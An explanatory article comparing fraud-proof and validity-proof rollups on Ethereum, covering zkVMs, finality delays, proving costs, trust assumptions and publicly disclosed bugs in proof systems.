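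Wrapping makes the contract depend on the setup and on elliptic curves as well as on the hash function, so the wrapped proof loses the STARK's resistance to quantum computers. For proofs of Ethereum's own blocks, the Ethereum Foundation (2025) ruled out wrappers that use a trusted setup. Those proofs go to the computers that run the network instead of to a contract that pays gas for each operation, so they can be far larger than 260 bytes.

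### Proving ordinary programs

Developers used to write the constraints for each application by hand, often in special languages. Changing the application meant changing its circuit. A zero-knowledge virtual machine, or zkVM, instead has constraints that describe a processor, usually one with the open RISC-V instruction set. Developers write a program in a language such as Rust and compile it as they would for a real chip. The same prover can handle any program, because the program is data that the simulated processor reads.

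Succinct's *SP1 Hypercube Is Now Live on Mainnet* quotes a customer who replaced thousands of lines of circuit code with a simple Rust program. Succinct chose this example, but the saving is plausible because SP1's constraints cover 62 RISC-V instructions, and its makers have to get them right only once. Simulating a processor also adds work, since a step that a hand-written circuit could express in one equation may take many instructions. zkVMs avoid some of this extra work by using dedicated tables for common operations such as hash functions.

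OP Succinct is an add-on that adds validity proofs to existing rollups built with the OP Stack, the software behind OP Mainnet. Optimism already had a Rust program, Kona, that computes the rollup's new state from the old state and the batch. OP Succinct runs Kona inside SP1 and changes only one contract on Ethereum and the component that posts state roots. The software that executes users' transactions stays the same.

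Kona runs as part of a "range program", which covers 1,800 blocks by default. The range program also checks that its transaction data matches what the rollup published on Ethereum, by following hashes back to a particular Ethereum block. Without that check, Dan could correctly execute a batch he had made up. A second program, the aggregation program, checks the proofs for several consecutive ranges and confirms that each range starts where the last one ended. SP1 proves this run too and wraps the result, by default in PLONK. The proposer then sends the proof and the new root to the contract.

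The contract also has to check which program the proof is about. Dan could write a program that gives him everybody's tokens, run it in SP1, and obtain a valid proof that he did so. The contract therefore stores a verification key for the aggregation program, derived from its compiled code, and a commitment to the key of the range program. A proof about any other program fails the check. When the developers change either program, they recompile it and the contract's owner registers the new keys, but nobody has to write a new circuit.

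## How long each design takes to reach finality

When Alice pays Bob on a rollup, the sequencer (the server that orders users' transactions) confirms the payment in about a second on Linea and 200 milliseconds on Base. The transaction isn't on Ethereum yet, so she has to rely on the sequencer's confirmation. According to Base's *Transaction Finality*, the batch containing her transaction reaches Ethereum after roughly two minutes, and after about 20 minutes Ethereum itself will not reverse it.

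From then on, the order of the transactions is fixed. Anyone who runs a rollup node can compute the result, so Alice and Bob can treat the payment as settled. The contract still waits for challengers or for a proof, but this delays only people moving money or messages to Ethereum. A successful challenge leaves the rollup's transactions in place, though anyone whose withdrawal relied on the discarded root has to prove the withdrawal again against a correct root.

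Projects name these points differently. Linea's *Transaction finality* uses "hard finality" for the point when Ethereum finalises the block in which the contract checked the proof, while Arbitrum uses "full settlement" for the point when withdrawals can go ahead. The delays below are measured to that later point.

### Waiting for challengers

With fraud proofs, a withdrawal takes

time until someone posts a root that includes it + challenge window + any extra delay before the contract pays.

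The challenge window makes up nearly all of the time to finality. L2BEAT's *Arbitrum One* lists a minimum of 15 minutes between posted roots and a window of 6 days and 8 hours, so even an hour's wait for the next root would add less than 1%. The window's odd length is unintended. Arbitrum's developers set it assuming that Ethereum produced a block every 13 seconds, and Ethereum now produces one every 12.

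If somebody posts a rival root and both sides play as slowly as they can, confirmation can take 12 days and 17 hours. The contract adds two days after a challenge, which brings the worst case to nearly 15 days.

The Beryl upgrade shortened Alice's seven-day wait on Base to five days, or to one day if two different kinds of proof support the same root. Posting the root usually adds 20 to 60 minutes.

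### Why the window is about a week

The moves of a dispute take hours, and most of the week is there to allow time to recover from a censorship attack. Someone who controls a majority of Ethereum's validators, the computers that vote on its blocks, can keep Carol's moves off the chain until her time runs out. The attacker could then get Dan's false root confirmed, though they can't take tokens from an ordinary Ethereum account without the owner's signature. The remedy is a fork, in which everybody else switches to a version of Ethereum that excludes the attacking validators. L2BEAT's *Optimistic rollups, the challenge period and strong censorship attacks* allows one day to detect the attack, five days to agree on a fork, write it and activate it, and one day for Carol to make her moves. A single-move dispute would save only part of that last day, which is why L2BEAT says the biggest misconception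 about the subject is that fewer rounds permit a much shorter window.

The five days for a fork are a guess. A reader of L2BEAT's post objected that the fork after the attack on The DAO, an investment fund on Ethereum, took nearly a month. An attacker could also use up a seven-day clock without blocking any transaction for a whole day. The honest side makes about 35 of the roughly 70 moves in an Arbitrum dispute, so delaying each of its moves by five hours would be enough. The timeline works only if people detect these short delays within a day too.

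RISC Zero's *Why Kailua unlocks fast finality* argues that no challenge window, from minutes to years, is long enough against a dishonest majority. RISC Zero develops a zkVM and has an interest in shorter windows. Its argument holds if the majority stays in control, but a one-week window is meant to give users time to remove that majority with a fork. The disagreement is over whether Ethereum's users could organise a fork that quickly.

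Against weaker attacks, a shorter window is enough, and the number of moves matters again. Suppose 99% of blocks leave out Carol's transaction. Ethereum produces 900 blocks in three hours, and the chance that all 900 exclude it is 0.99^900, or about 0.01%. L2BEAT therefore allows three hours per move, or about four and a half days for 35 moves. Another reader suggested splitting the disputed run into 4,096 parts at a time, so that each side needs only four moves, which would take 12 hours at the same rate.

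L2BEAT has since lowered the minimum window it requires for Stage 1, the middle of its three maturity ratings, from seven days to five. In its *Stage 1 update*, it reasons that these rollups already have a council that can change their contracts instantly, and that this council is a likelier threat than a takeover of Ethereum. One of the five days allows for an attacker bribing block producers to leave out a transaction, which Berger, Felten and colleagues analysed as a bidding contest in *Economic Censorship Games in Fraud Proofs*. To keep Carol's transaction out, the attacker must pay each block's producer at least the tip she offers. Ethereum produces 7,200 blocks a day, so a tip of about $14 million would force the attacker to spend $100 billion to exclude her for one day. L2BEAT considers this acceptable, although $14 million is a lot for Carol to have at hand.

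The other four days cover network failures. Buterin proposed an upper bound of 12 hours for these, based on the worst incidents in Ethereum's history, so the four days are eight times his figure. L2BEAT still requires seven days for Stage 2, its highest rating.

### Waiting for a proof

A withdrawal under validity proofs takes

time to fill a batch + proving time + time for Ethereum to include and finalise the proof + any safety delay.

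StarkWare says a secure withdrawal takes as long as generating a proof, "typically 10 minutes or less". But proving is only part of the wait, and some rollups take far longer in total.

Linea's documentation gives a median time to finality of about two hours and a maximum of 16 hours under normal conditions. Ethereum's finality accounts for only 12.8 minutes of that. Part of the rest came from submitting proofs in infrequent large batches, which saves gas. Linea's *Release notes* describe this practice and a release planned for June 2026 that would submit proofs continuously and bring the delay under 30 minutes.

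The change seems to have at least partly happened. L2BEAT recorded a state update every two and a half hours on average in March 2026 and one every ten minutes by October, so the two-hour median may be out of date. But frequent updates don't necessarily mean short waits, because a rollup can prove batches in parallel and post a result every ten minutes even if each batch takes an hour to prove. Linea's updates also stopped for 2 days and 8 hours in September and for 2 days and 20 hours in October. Alice couldn't have completed a new withdrawal during either gap.

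ZKsync Era makes users wait while its contract holds each batch for a set time, so that a Security Council can freeze the chain if it notices a serious problem. The concern is practical, since the operators had to pause the proof system in July 2025 because of a vulnerability. In Matter Labs' *[ZIP-2] Reduce the execution delay from 21 hours to 3 hours* (2024), the company behind ZKsync argued that the newly formed council could react within three hours, and the token holders agreed. L2BEAT's *ZKsync Era* records an increase from three hours to one day in October 2026.

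The safety delay can overlap with proving. It starts when the operator commits the batch to Ethereum, as bxpana of the Matter Labs team explained after the earlier reduction. The wait after that point is therefore at least the longer of the delay and the proving time. Proving took two to three hours in 2024, so Matter Labs saw no benefit then in a delay below three hours. With a delay of one day, faster proving doesn't shorten Alice's wait.

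L2BEAT also lists a gap of 21 hours and 32 minutes in ZKsync Era's state updates on 7 and 8 October. The new rule probably caused it. The contract had been accepting batches once they were three hours old, so when the rule raised the minimum age to a day, the next batch had to wait about 21 more hours.

The table combines these figures with those for Base's updates, which come from L2BEAT's *Base Chain*. The gaps it lists are the longest in the 30 days before L2BEAT's October 2026 readings.

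| Rollup | What the contract waits for | Time between state updates | Main wait | Longest gap in updates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arbitrum One | Challengers | At least 15 minutes | 6 days 8 hours | None listed |
| Base | Challengers, after an initial proof | 48 minutes on average | 5 days, or 1 day with two proofs | 23 hours 21 minutes |
| ZKsync Era | Proof and safety delay | 57 minutes on average | 1 day | 21 hours 32 minutes |
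| Linea | Proof | 10 minutes on average | About 2 hours (median) | 2 days 20 hours |

Linea's median time to finality is about 1/76 of Arbitrum One's challenge window. ZKsync Era's delay is about 1/6 of that window, no shorter than Base's faster path. Validity proofs remove the need to wait for challengers, but the time users save depends on how often operators produce proofs and how much they trust their own proof system.

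### Paying users early

Most people who leave an optimistic rollup don't have to wait out the window themselves. A liquidity provider keeps money on both chains. Alice sends it her 40 tokens on the rollup, and it pays her slightly less than 40 on Ethereum within minutes. The provider can then withdraw the 40 tokens through the contract and wait out the window, which stays the same length. It can run a rollup node to confirm Alice's payment long before the contract accepts the withdrawal. Alice has to trust the provider's security, as Linea's *Finality design* cautions.

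The provider's main cost from the delay is the interest it could have earned elsewhere:

cost = amount × yearly interest rate × days waited / 365.

At 5% a year, tying up $1 million costs about $959 for seven days, $137 for one day and $6 for one hour. Arbitrum One's window costs $868. Alice's share is small, at 96 cents per $1,000 for a full week. Her fee also has to cover transaction costs, the provider's profit, and the risk that something goes wrong before the contract pays.

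Transfers in the other direction reduce the cost further. On one day in October 2026, $57.5 million left Arbitrum One and $48.2 million arrived, according to L2BEAT. If all of this had moved to or from Ethereum through one provider, the provider could have used the arriving customers' money on Ethereum to pay those who were leaving, and would have had to withdraw only the difference of about $9.3 million through the contract. Waiting out the window for that amount would have cost about $8,050, or 14 cents per $1,000 paid out.

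Fast transfers do seem to be the norm. The same figures give an average transfer time of 19 minutes over some 15,400 transfers. Even if every other transfer had been instantaneous, no more than about 33 of them could have waited for the full window without pushing the average higher. (L2BEAT may not count every slow withdrawal, so the true number could be larger.)

The amount of money providers need is a bigger constraint than the interest. At $9.3 million a day, the provider in this example would have about $59 million tied up at any time. With a one-hour wait, it would need less than $400,000 for the same steady flow. If users panicked and all tried to leave at once, few arrivals would offset them, and the provider could run out of money on Ethereum when demand was highest. Optimism (2026) gave locked capital as a reason for moving to validity proofs, citing custody firms that have to lock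 client assets for a week.

Some assets can't be advanced. A provider can pay Alice a common currency from its own stock because one token is as good as another. If she owns a unique token, such as the deed to a particular digital artwork, nobody has a second one on Ethereum to give her. StarkWare cites this as an advantage of validity proofs. A provider could still lend her money against the token or buy it from her, but she would have to wait for the token itself.

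The same is true of messages that carry an instruction instead of money. When Arbitrum's token holders vote on the rollup to change its contracts on Ethereum, their decision waits eight days on the rollup, then goes through the challenge window of 6 days and 8 hours, and then waits three more days on Ethereum. No provider can carry out the upgrade early, because the contracts on Ethereum act only on a message that has passed the challenge window.

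## What each design costs

Delay is only one of the costs on which the two designs differ. Let E be the cost of running the computation once. The proposer pays E under either design, so it drops out of the comparison. Fraud proofs then add

wE + pD + L,

where w is the number of challengers who re-run the computation, p is the chance of a dispute, D is the cost of a dispute, and L is the cost of delay, mainly interest on money that waits out the challenge window. Validity proofs add

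kE + V,

where k is the proving overhead (the cost of proving the computation divided by the cost of running it once) and V is the cost of checking the proof.

Validity proofs are cheaper when kE + V is less than wE + pD + L. Subtracting V from both sides and dividing by E gives

k < w + (pD + L − V)/E.

The right-hand side is the break-even overhead. Each challenger raises it by one, because each pays for one more run. The fraction expresses the other costs as a number of runs. Suppose a computation costs $10, three challengers re-run it, and disputes and delay together cost $50 more than checking a proof. The break-even overhead is 3 + 50/10 = 8, so a proof is worth buying if it costs less than $80.

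If the computation costs little to run, even a modest cost of delay equals the cost of many runs, so a high proving overhead can be acceptable. For an expensive computation, such as a large neural network, the same delay equals the cost of fewer runs, and the break-even overhead approaches the number of challengers.

The formula adds up costs regardless of who pays them. A rollup's operator pays for validity proofs and passes the expense on to all users in fees, while the delay from fraud proofs affects only users who withdraw. An operator may therefore keep fraud proofs even when validity proofs would be cheaper overall.

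### The price of proving a rollup

In 2025, Teixeira and a co-author, both researchers at Cartesi, estimated that proving one rollup block costs about $0.33. Their example rollup produces a block of 5 million gas every two seconds, or 302,400 blocks a week. They put the weekly cost of the proofs at $100,800, which is about $5.2 million a year.

To apply the formula, suppose that a server able to keep up with this rollup costs $50 a week. The proving overhead is then about 2,000. Ten challengers cost $500 a week. Dave's designers expect a defender to spend about 7 ETH on transactions in a large dispute. If an ETH is worth $3,000, one such dispute every two years costs about $200 a week. This overstates the cost, because the attacker's bonds would repay it. Teixeira and a co-author allow 500,000 gas for checking a proof, which costs $1.50 at a billionth of an ETH per unit of gas. One check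 an hour costs about $250 a week.

Without the cost of delay, the break-even overhead is 10 + (200 − 250)/50 = 9, and the actual overhead is more than 200 times that. Delay would have to cost users about $99,000 a week for the two designs to break even. At 5% interest and a seven-day wait, that would require users to withdraw about $104 million from the rollup every week.

Arbitrum estimates that proving Arbitrum One would cost about $14 million a year, or roughly $270,000 a week. If the net withdrawals in the October 2026 example are typical, delay on Arbitrum One costs about $56,000 a week, so proving would have to cost about a fifth of that estimate to break even.

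These results depend heavily on the price of a proof, and the published prices differ enormously. On public dashboards, the researchers found an average of about $0.06 for a block of Ethereum itself, with large differences in price and security between zkVMs:

| zkVM | Cost per Ethereum block | At least 128 bits of security? | Resists quantum computers? |
|---|---|---|---|
| R0VM | $0.21 | No | Yes |
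| ZisK | $0.075 | Yes | No |
| Pico | $0.03 | No | Yes |
| SP1 Hypercube | $0.02 | No | No |

Rollup blocks cost more to prove than Ethereum blocks. The researchers cite a fourfold overhead for OP Mainnet reported by the developers of Kailua, RISC Zero's software for adding proofs to rollups. With Succinct, they report, the cost rises from $0.02 for an Ethereum block to $0.21 for an OP Mainnet block. Their highest estimate is for RISC Zero's proving service, Bonsai, which might charge $14 to $22 for an OP Mainnet block, or $221 million to $347 million a year.

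Succinct's tenfold increase is probably not all overhead. Succinct published the 21-cent figure when it introduced OP Succinct in 2024, before SP1 Hypercube existed, so the comparison seems to be between an old price for rollup blocks and a new price for Ethereum blocks. Succinct's test blocks on OP Mainnet held 5.7 million gas on average, so 21 cents per block works out to 3.7 cents per million gas. On Base, a block of 23.9 million gas cost 62 cents, or 2.6 cents per million. The Cartesi estimate comes to 6.6 cents per million. It was meant to be charitable to proving and is far below Bonsai's prices, but it is about twice what Succinct had already reported.

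In reply to the post, a Kailua developer said that Bonsai's prices were "very outdated" and that Boundless, a marketplace for proofs, had been fully proving Base, OP Mainnet and other rollups "almost for free". The researchers answered that they had deliberately avoided Bonsai's prices, and asked for a source.

Boundless advertises a price for Base of about 27 cents per block. At one block every two seconds, that is $4.3 million a year. But Base's blocks are large, and if they still hold as much gas as in Succinct's test, the price is about 1.1 cents per million gas, a sixth of the Cartesi estimate. The developer was therefore right that proving had become much cheaper, though Boundless sells proofs and has a reason to advertise low prices. Boundless also reports a median price of $0.04 per billion processor cycles, about 73% less than at its launch.

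### Larger batches and busier rollups

The verification cost V is incurred once per proof, so the cost per transaction falls as the batch grows. If V is 500,000 gas, each transaction's share is 50,000 gas in a batch of ten and 50 gas in a batch of 10,000.

If the contract checked a separate proof for every block of the example rollup, it would use 151 billion gas a week, or 5% of Ethereum's capacity at a limit of 60 million gas per block. On the assumptions above, the checks would cost about $454,000 a week, over four times as much as making the proofs. With one check an hour, V is already so small that longer batches save little and make users wait longer.

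Batching does not reduce the main expense, kE, because the prover still has to prove every step of every transaction. The Cartesi researchers assume that proving a block takes 3.5 minutes. At that speed, a rollup that produces a block every two seconds needs 105 provers running in parallel, and one that produces blocks twice as often needs 210.

They extend the example to a rollup with 400 times the throughput, or a billion gas per second. Its proofs would cost about $40 million a week, and the price of proving would have to fall by 99.75% to match the original weekly cost. A dispute under Dave would need only a few more rounds.

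The Kailua developer objected, on the related issue of a budget for disputes, that a rollup should try to keep the cost per transaction stable rather than the total cost. That's fair, because a rollup with 400 times as many transactions can also collect more fees. The total cost of re-execution grows too, because challengers have to run every transaction. The ten in the example would pay $200,000 a week instead of $500. The researchers list a laptop as sufficient for defending the larger rollup, which seems optimistic.

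Still, higher throughput can favour fraud proofs. If users withdraw the same amount, L stays the same while E grows, so the break-even overhead falls. In the example, a delay cost of $99,000 a week justified an overhead of about 2,000. At 400 times the throughput, the same cost justifies an overhead of only about 15.

The overhead also depends on which transactions the rollup processes. Ethereum sets gas prices for ordinary execution, and some operations take far more proving time per unit of gas than others. *Measuring Per-Opcode Proving Time* estimates the extra proving time for each operation separately. Ethproofs (2025), the Ethereum Foundation team that tracks proofs of Ethereum blocks, planned to collect "prover killers", blocks that several of the most reliable provers fail to prove within eight seconds. An operator who has only enough proving capacity for the average block can fall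 behind when users send transactions that use many of the slow-to-prove operations.

### Proving Ethereum blocks in real time

The same zkVMs can prove blocks of Ethereum itself, and most public measurements of their speed come from this task. A prover works in real time if it finishes each proof within the 12 seconds between Ethereum's blocks. In July 2025, the Ethereum Foundation set a stricter target of 10 seconds for 99% of blocks, on hardware that costs at most $100,000 and draws at most 10 kilowatts, with 128 bits of security (100 at first). Sixteen RTX 5090 graphics cards draw up to 9.2 kilowatts (575 watts each), which is probably why so many teams test with sixteen.

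Two months earlier, SP1 Hypercube had needed 200 of the older RTX 4090 cards to prove 93% of 10,000 blocks in real time, according to The Block's *Succinct introduces zkVM ‘SP1 Hypercube,’ claims real-time Ethereum proving*. The table shows later results from Succinct's *SP1 Hypercube Achieves Real Time Proving with 16 GPUs*, Sun's *Proving Ethereum in Real Time on 4 GPUs* (2026), and EconoTimes' *Celestia Posts 3.07 Tb/s Fibre Result as ZKsync Tests Ethereum Proving* (2026).

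| Date | Prover | Hardware | Blocks tested | Proving time | Security |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | SP1 Hypercube | 16 RTX 5090 | 954 | 99.7% under 12 s, 95.4% under 10 s | Not stated |
| July 2026 | OpenVM 2.1 Preview | 4 RTX 5090 | 7,200 | 99% within 9.7 s | 100 bits, proven |
| July 2026 | OpenVM 2.1 Preview | 16 RTX 5090 | 7,200 | 99% within 3.7 s | 100 bits, proven |
| October 2026 | Airbender Prime | 1 RTX PRO 6000 | 7,200 | 99% within 10 s | Not stated |

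Of the 954 blocks in Succinct's result, about three missed the 12-second limit and about 44 missed the 10-second limit. L2BEAT lists the current version of SP1 Hypercube at 98 bits of proven security. Airbender Prime needs the least hardware, but ZKsync's result is hard to compare with the others because it doesn't include a security level. According to L2BEAT, the first release of Airbender had a target of 81 bits, but Prime may differ.

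Ethereum's own throughput is also due to rise, as its planned Glamsterdam upgrade aims to raise the limit from 60 million to 200 million gas per block. Sun, who works at OpenVM's developer Axiom, argues that proving speed is increasing faster than the gas limit. That may be so, but if proving time grows in proportion to gas, the 3.7 seconds on sixteen cards would become 12.3 seconds, slightly longer than the time between blocks.

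Validators don't yet rely on such proofs. In October 2026, an Ethereum Foundation engineer tested OpenVM on Sepolia, a test network, using eight RTX 5090 graphics cards for each of two versions of Ethereum's execution software. The proofs took six to seven seconds (EconoTimes, *Ethereum Sepolia Trial Produces Block Proofs in 6 to 7 Seconds*, 2026), but the engineer told validators to keep executing blocks themselves.

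Prices fell along with proving times. Ethproofs reported in December 2025 that the cost of proving an Ethereum block had dropped since January from $1.69 to under one cent. That is at least a 169-fold reduction, but the same review also describes it as 15-fold, and Kadianakis gives 45-fold. The figures may mix averages with the best results. Ethproofs did not tie the price to a single security level or type of hardware, and it acknowledged that its method relied on stale cloud prices. It has chosen a fixed hourly rate for an RTX 5090 as its new baseline and plans to report energy per proof instead of dollars.

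A price for specific hardware is easier to interpret. *OpenVM is live on EthProofs* (Sun, 2025) reported that proving a block on a single RTX 4090 took 2.5 minutes on average and cost under 3 cents. If renting an RTX 5090 costs $1 an hour, the four-card setup from July 2026, which has 100 bits of proven security, costs 1.3 cents per block to run continuously, or about $35,000 a year. Electricity is a small part of this cost, since an average proof uses about 3.2 watt-hours.

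This price changes the earlier comparison. Ethereum's fee rule aims for half-full blocks, so at the current gas limit Ethereum processes about 2.5 million gas per second, the same as the example rollup. With the fourfold overhead for rollup blocks, the rollup's proofs would cost about $2,700 a week instead of $100,000, and k would be about 54 instead of 2,000. Validity proofs would then be cheaper overall once about $2.3 million left the rollup each week, instead of $104 million.

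A real operator would pay more. Sun advises against using the preview version in production, and the calculation leaves out spare machines, staff and the prover's profit. The Cartesi researchers add that a rollup may want several independent proof systems, which would at least double the cost. But even at ten times the price, the threshold would be only about $28 million a week.

### Why fraud proofs look almost free

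A rollup with fraud proofs pays for neither proofs nor disputes while nobody posts a false result. The Cartesi researchers say running one costs about zero at such times. Ten re-runs cost $500 a week in the example, but the rollup may not have to pay for them, because exchanges and other businesses run nodes for their own purposes and can compare their results with the posted roots.

Some costs don't appear in the operator's computing bill. People who withdraw pay for the delay, and proposers lose interest on their bonds. At 5% annual interest, locking up Arbitrum One's recommended bond of 3,600 ETH for a year costs 180 ETH, or about $10,000 a week at $3,000 per ETH. Defenders also need money on hand for a dispute, and designs that settle disputes with validity proofs need proving capacity in reserve.

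The formula also leaves out the loss if a false result becomes final. With no challengers, w is zero and there are no disputes, so the formula gives the lowest cost when the rollup is least safe. A term qX accounts for this risk, where q is the chance that a false root goes unchallenged and X is the amount an attacker could take. If X is the $3.4 billion that Arbitrum One's contract held in October 2024, a one-in-a-thousand chance per year adds an expected cost of $3.4 million a year, not much less than Boundless's price for proving every block of Base. Validity proofs need a similar term for errors in the proof system, and both probabilities are hard to estimate from years without a failure.

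## What each design trusts, and who must stay online

A false root can get through for different reasons under the two designs. For the contract to turn Dan's root away, the following must hold:

| | Fraud proofs | Validity proofs |
|---|---|---|
| People | At least one honest challenger is online and can pay for a dispute | Nobody has to be online |
| Base chain | It runs the contract correctly and includes the challenger's moves in time | It runs the contract correctly |
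| Data | The proposer has published the batch | Not needed to reject a false root |
| Software | The rollup's program, the challenger's node, the dispute machine and the contract are correct | The rollup's program, the constraints, and the code that checks proofs are correct |
| Cryptography | The hash function is collision-resistant | The proof system is sound, including any wrapper |
| Setup | None | For Groth16 and PLONK, at least one participant destroyed their share of the secret |

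Honest challengers can't protect Alice if they can't afford the bond, however many of them there are. Teixeira and a co-author therefore define "one honest validator" as a unit of honest resources, meaning capital and computing power. Challengers must also compute the correct root. If they all run the same node software as the proposer and it has a bug, they will compute the same wrong root and see nothing to dispute.

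Censorship on the base chain threatens Alice's money only under fraud proofs. If an attacker keeps a validity proof off Ethereum, the contract doesn't update. Missing data also lets a false root through only under fraud proofs, but it can leave users unable to withdraw under either design.

### When everybody is offline

With every challenger offline, safety fails. With every prover offline, only liveness does.

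Challengers' failures often have a shared cause, which makes it much more likely that all of them miss the same window. Suppose five challengers watch a rollup, and each misses a given window with probability 1%. If their failures are independent, all five miss the same window with probability 0.01^5, or one in ten billion. If a bad software update or an outage at a common cloud provider takes out all five in one window out of a thousand, the risk is ten million times larger. A sixth challenger on the same software and cloud would hardly reduce it. Dan still has to attack in the right week, and he loses a bond each time he fails.

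The second failure is easier to repair. When the provers return, they work through the backlog, and Alice gets her 40 tokens late. Linea's long gap in October 2026 was this kind of failure. But if the provers never return and nobody is allowed to replace them, Alice loses her tokens just as she would if Dan had stolen them.

According to Teixeira and a co-author, ZK rollups generally let outsiders submit proofs as a fallback, but the two knew of none that relied mainly on outsiders. Outsiders are hard to coordinate because nobody proves if the reward is below the cost of proving, and if it is above, several provers do the same work and only the first gets paid. Most operators therefore run their own provers, which leaves one company for a government to pressure or a hacker to attack. A volunteer with a hundredth of the necessary hardware would need 100 days to prove one day's batches.

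Some optimistic rollups now have this weakness too. On Base, each proposed root must come with an initial proof, which can be a validity proof or a signed result from a trusted execution environment (TEE), hardware that runs code in isolation. During the gap of nearly a day that L2BEAT records for October 2026, roots already on Ethereum could still pass through their challenge windows, but new withdrawals had no root to refer to.

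Anyone can step in and propose a root for Base, but only approved TEE provers can back one with a signature. An outsider would need a validity proof of 600 blocks and a bond of 0.05 ETH. At the 27 cents per block that Boundless advertises, the proof would cost $162, and keeping up with the chain would cost about $11,700 a day. Stepping in costs much less on a rollup that accepts roots without an initial proof, because the volunteer needs only a server and the bond.

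### Blocks that are hard to prove

An attacker can slow a ZK rollup by filling blocks with operations that are slow to prove. Suppose the operator has 10% more proving capacity than normal traffic requires, and the attacker fills a tenth of each block's gas with operations that take 20 times as long to prove per unit of gas. The load rises to 0.9 + 0.1 × 20 = 2.9 times its normal level, against a capacity of 1.1. After one hour, the provers are 1.8 hours of normal work behind. If the attack stops then, they need 18 hours to catch up using the spare 10%.

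The attacker pays ordinary fees for a tenth of the block space, a modest price for most of a day's delay. Challengers under fraud proofs are less exposed to this attack because they only re-execute transactions. The natural remedy is to charge for proving time. In January 2026, Ignacio Hagopian of the Ethereum Foundation described tools for measuring proving time, as part of a series on repricing Ethereum's operations.

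A bug can make a correct block impossible to prove. Completeness, the ability to prove every true result, matters for liveness just as soundness matters for safety. zkSecurity's *Introducing zkvmBlast* describes a testing tool that found seven completeness and correctness bugs in the zkVMs SP1, Pico and OpenVM.

Gunton (2026), in *On Formal Verification and a Bug in SP1 Hypercube*, traced another such bug to a missing step. The RISC-V instruction JALR adds a constant to a register, sets the lowest bit of the sum to zero and jumps to the resulting address. SP1 didn't clear the lowest bit, so the prover crashed whenever the sum was odd. Compilers almost never produce such a jump, which is probably why nobody had encountered the bug, but the official RISC-V tests include one. Gunton thought an attacker might be able to use the bug for denial of service. Succinct fixed it in version 6.1.0.

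### The mathematics behind the proofs

Validity proofs, often promoted as resting only on mathematics, have relied partly on conjectures about the low-degree test, including the ones that researchers disproved in November 2025.

The test is supposed to reject any table that differs from every low-degree polynomial in more than a fraction δ of its entries, where δ is the test's threshold. One query misses such a table with probability at most 1 − δ, so a higher threshold means fewer queries and shorter proofs. For a table with twofold redundancy, mathematicians had proved the test secure up to a threshold of about 29%. Many projects assumed it was secure almost up to 50%, the highest value that makes sense.

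Six papers on the problem appeared within a week, and by zkSecurity's count three of them disproved the conjecture. One was by Crites and Stewart, and another was *On Proximity Gaps for Reed–Solomon Codes* by Ben-Sasson, Carmon and colleagues (2025), three of whom work at StarkWare, which sells proofs of this kind. Thresholds close to the upper limit are unsafe. Many thresholds between the proven region and the refuted one are not known to be safe or unsafe, and both papers show that settling the question is as hard as list decoding, an old open problem in coding theory.

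Designers can repair this by moving the threshold just below the refuted region. This makes proofs at most 2–3% larger, whereas proven security doubles their size, but it still relies on a conjecture. Kadianakis warned that a system advertised at 100 bits of security might have only 80, which would make a forgery about a million times easier. Bitcoin's miners together compute 2^80 hashes in well under an hour, though on chips that can do nothing else. No forgery that exploits this weakness is publicly known.

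In a separate result from early 2025, *How to Prove False Statements*, Khovratovich, Rothblum and Soukhanov attacked a standard proof system based on GKR, a protocol that uses sumcheck. The attack exploits the Fiat–Shamir transform, which replaces the verifier's random choices with hashes. Security proofs for Fiat–Shamir usually treat the hash function as a random oracle, whose outputs nobody can predict without querying it. But a real hash function is a short program, and the computation being proved can include it. The researchers built a circuit that computes the verifier's "random" point as it runs, then arranges its values to pass the check at that point. Dan's toy proof would have succeeded in the same way if he had known that the verifier would pick 8.

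They did this for every choice of hash function. They also showed that any circuit has a rigged version that gives the same output on every input, but for which a prover can produce an accepted proof of any output, even a wrong one. Testing what a program computes is therefore not enough to show that its proofs are safe.

To use this against a rollup, Dan would first have to get a rigged program past the developers, because the contract accepts proofs about only one program. The cryptographer Bruce Schneier called the conditions "still highly contrived" in the Schneier on Security post *New Cryptanalysis of the Fiat-Shamir Protocol* and didn't expect practical attacks. He is probably right about ordinary programs. Recursion is closer to the dangerous case because a program that checks proofs has to compute the hash function anyway. One defence is to choose a hash function too complex for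 the circuit to compute, but a zkVM is meant to run any program, so it can't easily exclude a hash function.

### Bugs in the code

Most of the flaws found so far have been ordinary programming mistakes, and they have turned up in nearly every layer of the software.

In June 2025, RISC Zero repaired a missing constraint that, according to L2BEAT, affected every instruction using three registers. HackenProof's *Circuit Breaker* explains that a dishonest prover could make the machine treat the two inputs as the same value, so 40 divided by 5 could come out as 1. The verifier could not detect the error because the proof satisfied every constraint that existed.

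Other bugs were in the checks that connect one part of a proof to another. LambdaClass found that version 3 of SP1 could produce valid proofs of false statements. The attack combined two flaws, one of them a missing check, according to Blockworks' *Succinct’s SP1 bug sparks transparency debate in ZK security*. Succinct patched the flaws before any funds were at risk, but critics objected that it had told its customers, through GitHub and Telegram, rather than the wider public. CERT.hr's *CVE-2026-40323* (2026) describes a flaw in version 6's recursion that let a prover take a proof of one shard that the normal verifier would reject and build an acceptable recursive proof from it. Succinct fixed that flaw in version 6.1.0.

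Then in October 2026 the normal verifier turned out to be faulty. EconoTimes' *SP1 6.8.1 Closes a Rust Verifier Flaw That Could Pass Invalid Proofs* (2026) reports that a malicious prover could submit data whose stated dimensions didn't match its contents. The flaw affected unwrapped proofs sent directly to SP1's verifier written in Rust, which runs on ordinary computers.

A proof system can also be sound while a library that programs use inside it is not. In *AI meets Cryptography 2*, Chaliasos and Pham (2026) used an AI auditor to examine OpenVM. It found that OpenVM's library for pairings, the elliptic-curve operation behind Groth16, did not properly check a value supplied by the prover. A prover could therefore make any program that relied on the library accept a false pairing equation. The AI produced a working demonstration of the bug, and the researchers confirmed that an attacker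 could exploit it. OpenVM 1.6.0 fixes the bug.

Scroll, another ZK rollup, learned of a flaw in its verifier on 3 November 2026 and registered a repaired one a week later. EconoTimes' *Scroll Says 748 Finalizations During Vulnerability Period Used Regular Proofs* (2026) adds that Scroll's "enforced batch mode", which lets outsiders submit batches and proofs if the operators stop working, never opened during that time. The flaw apparently mattered only in that mode. If so, the rule that normally lets only operators submit proofs was a second safeguard, and opening the mode to keep the rollup running would have removed it.

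None of these bugs is known to have cost anybody money. But the bridge of zkLink Nova, a network that uses validity proofs, lost between $779,000 and $786,000 in one transaction. Fernandez (2026), in *zkLink Nova, una prueba forjada vacía su puente en Ethereum*, refers to a forged proof but attributes the loss to how the system tracked its state, and reports that the cryptography was not broken. Users can lose money either way, because a contract can check a proof correctly and still pay out wrongly if its code treats the proof as establishing something it doesn't.

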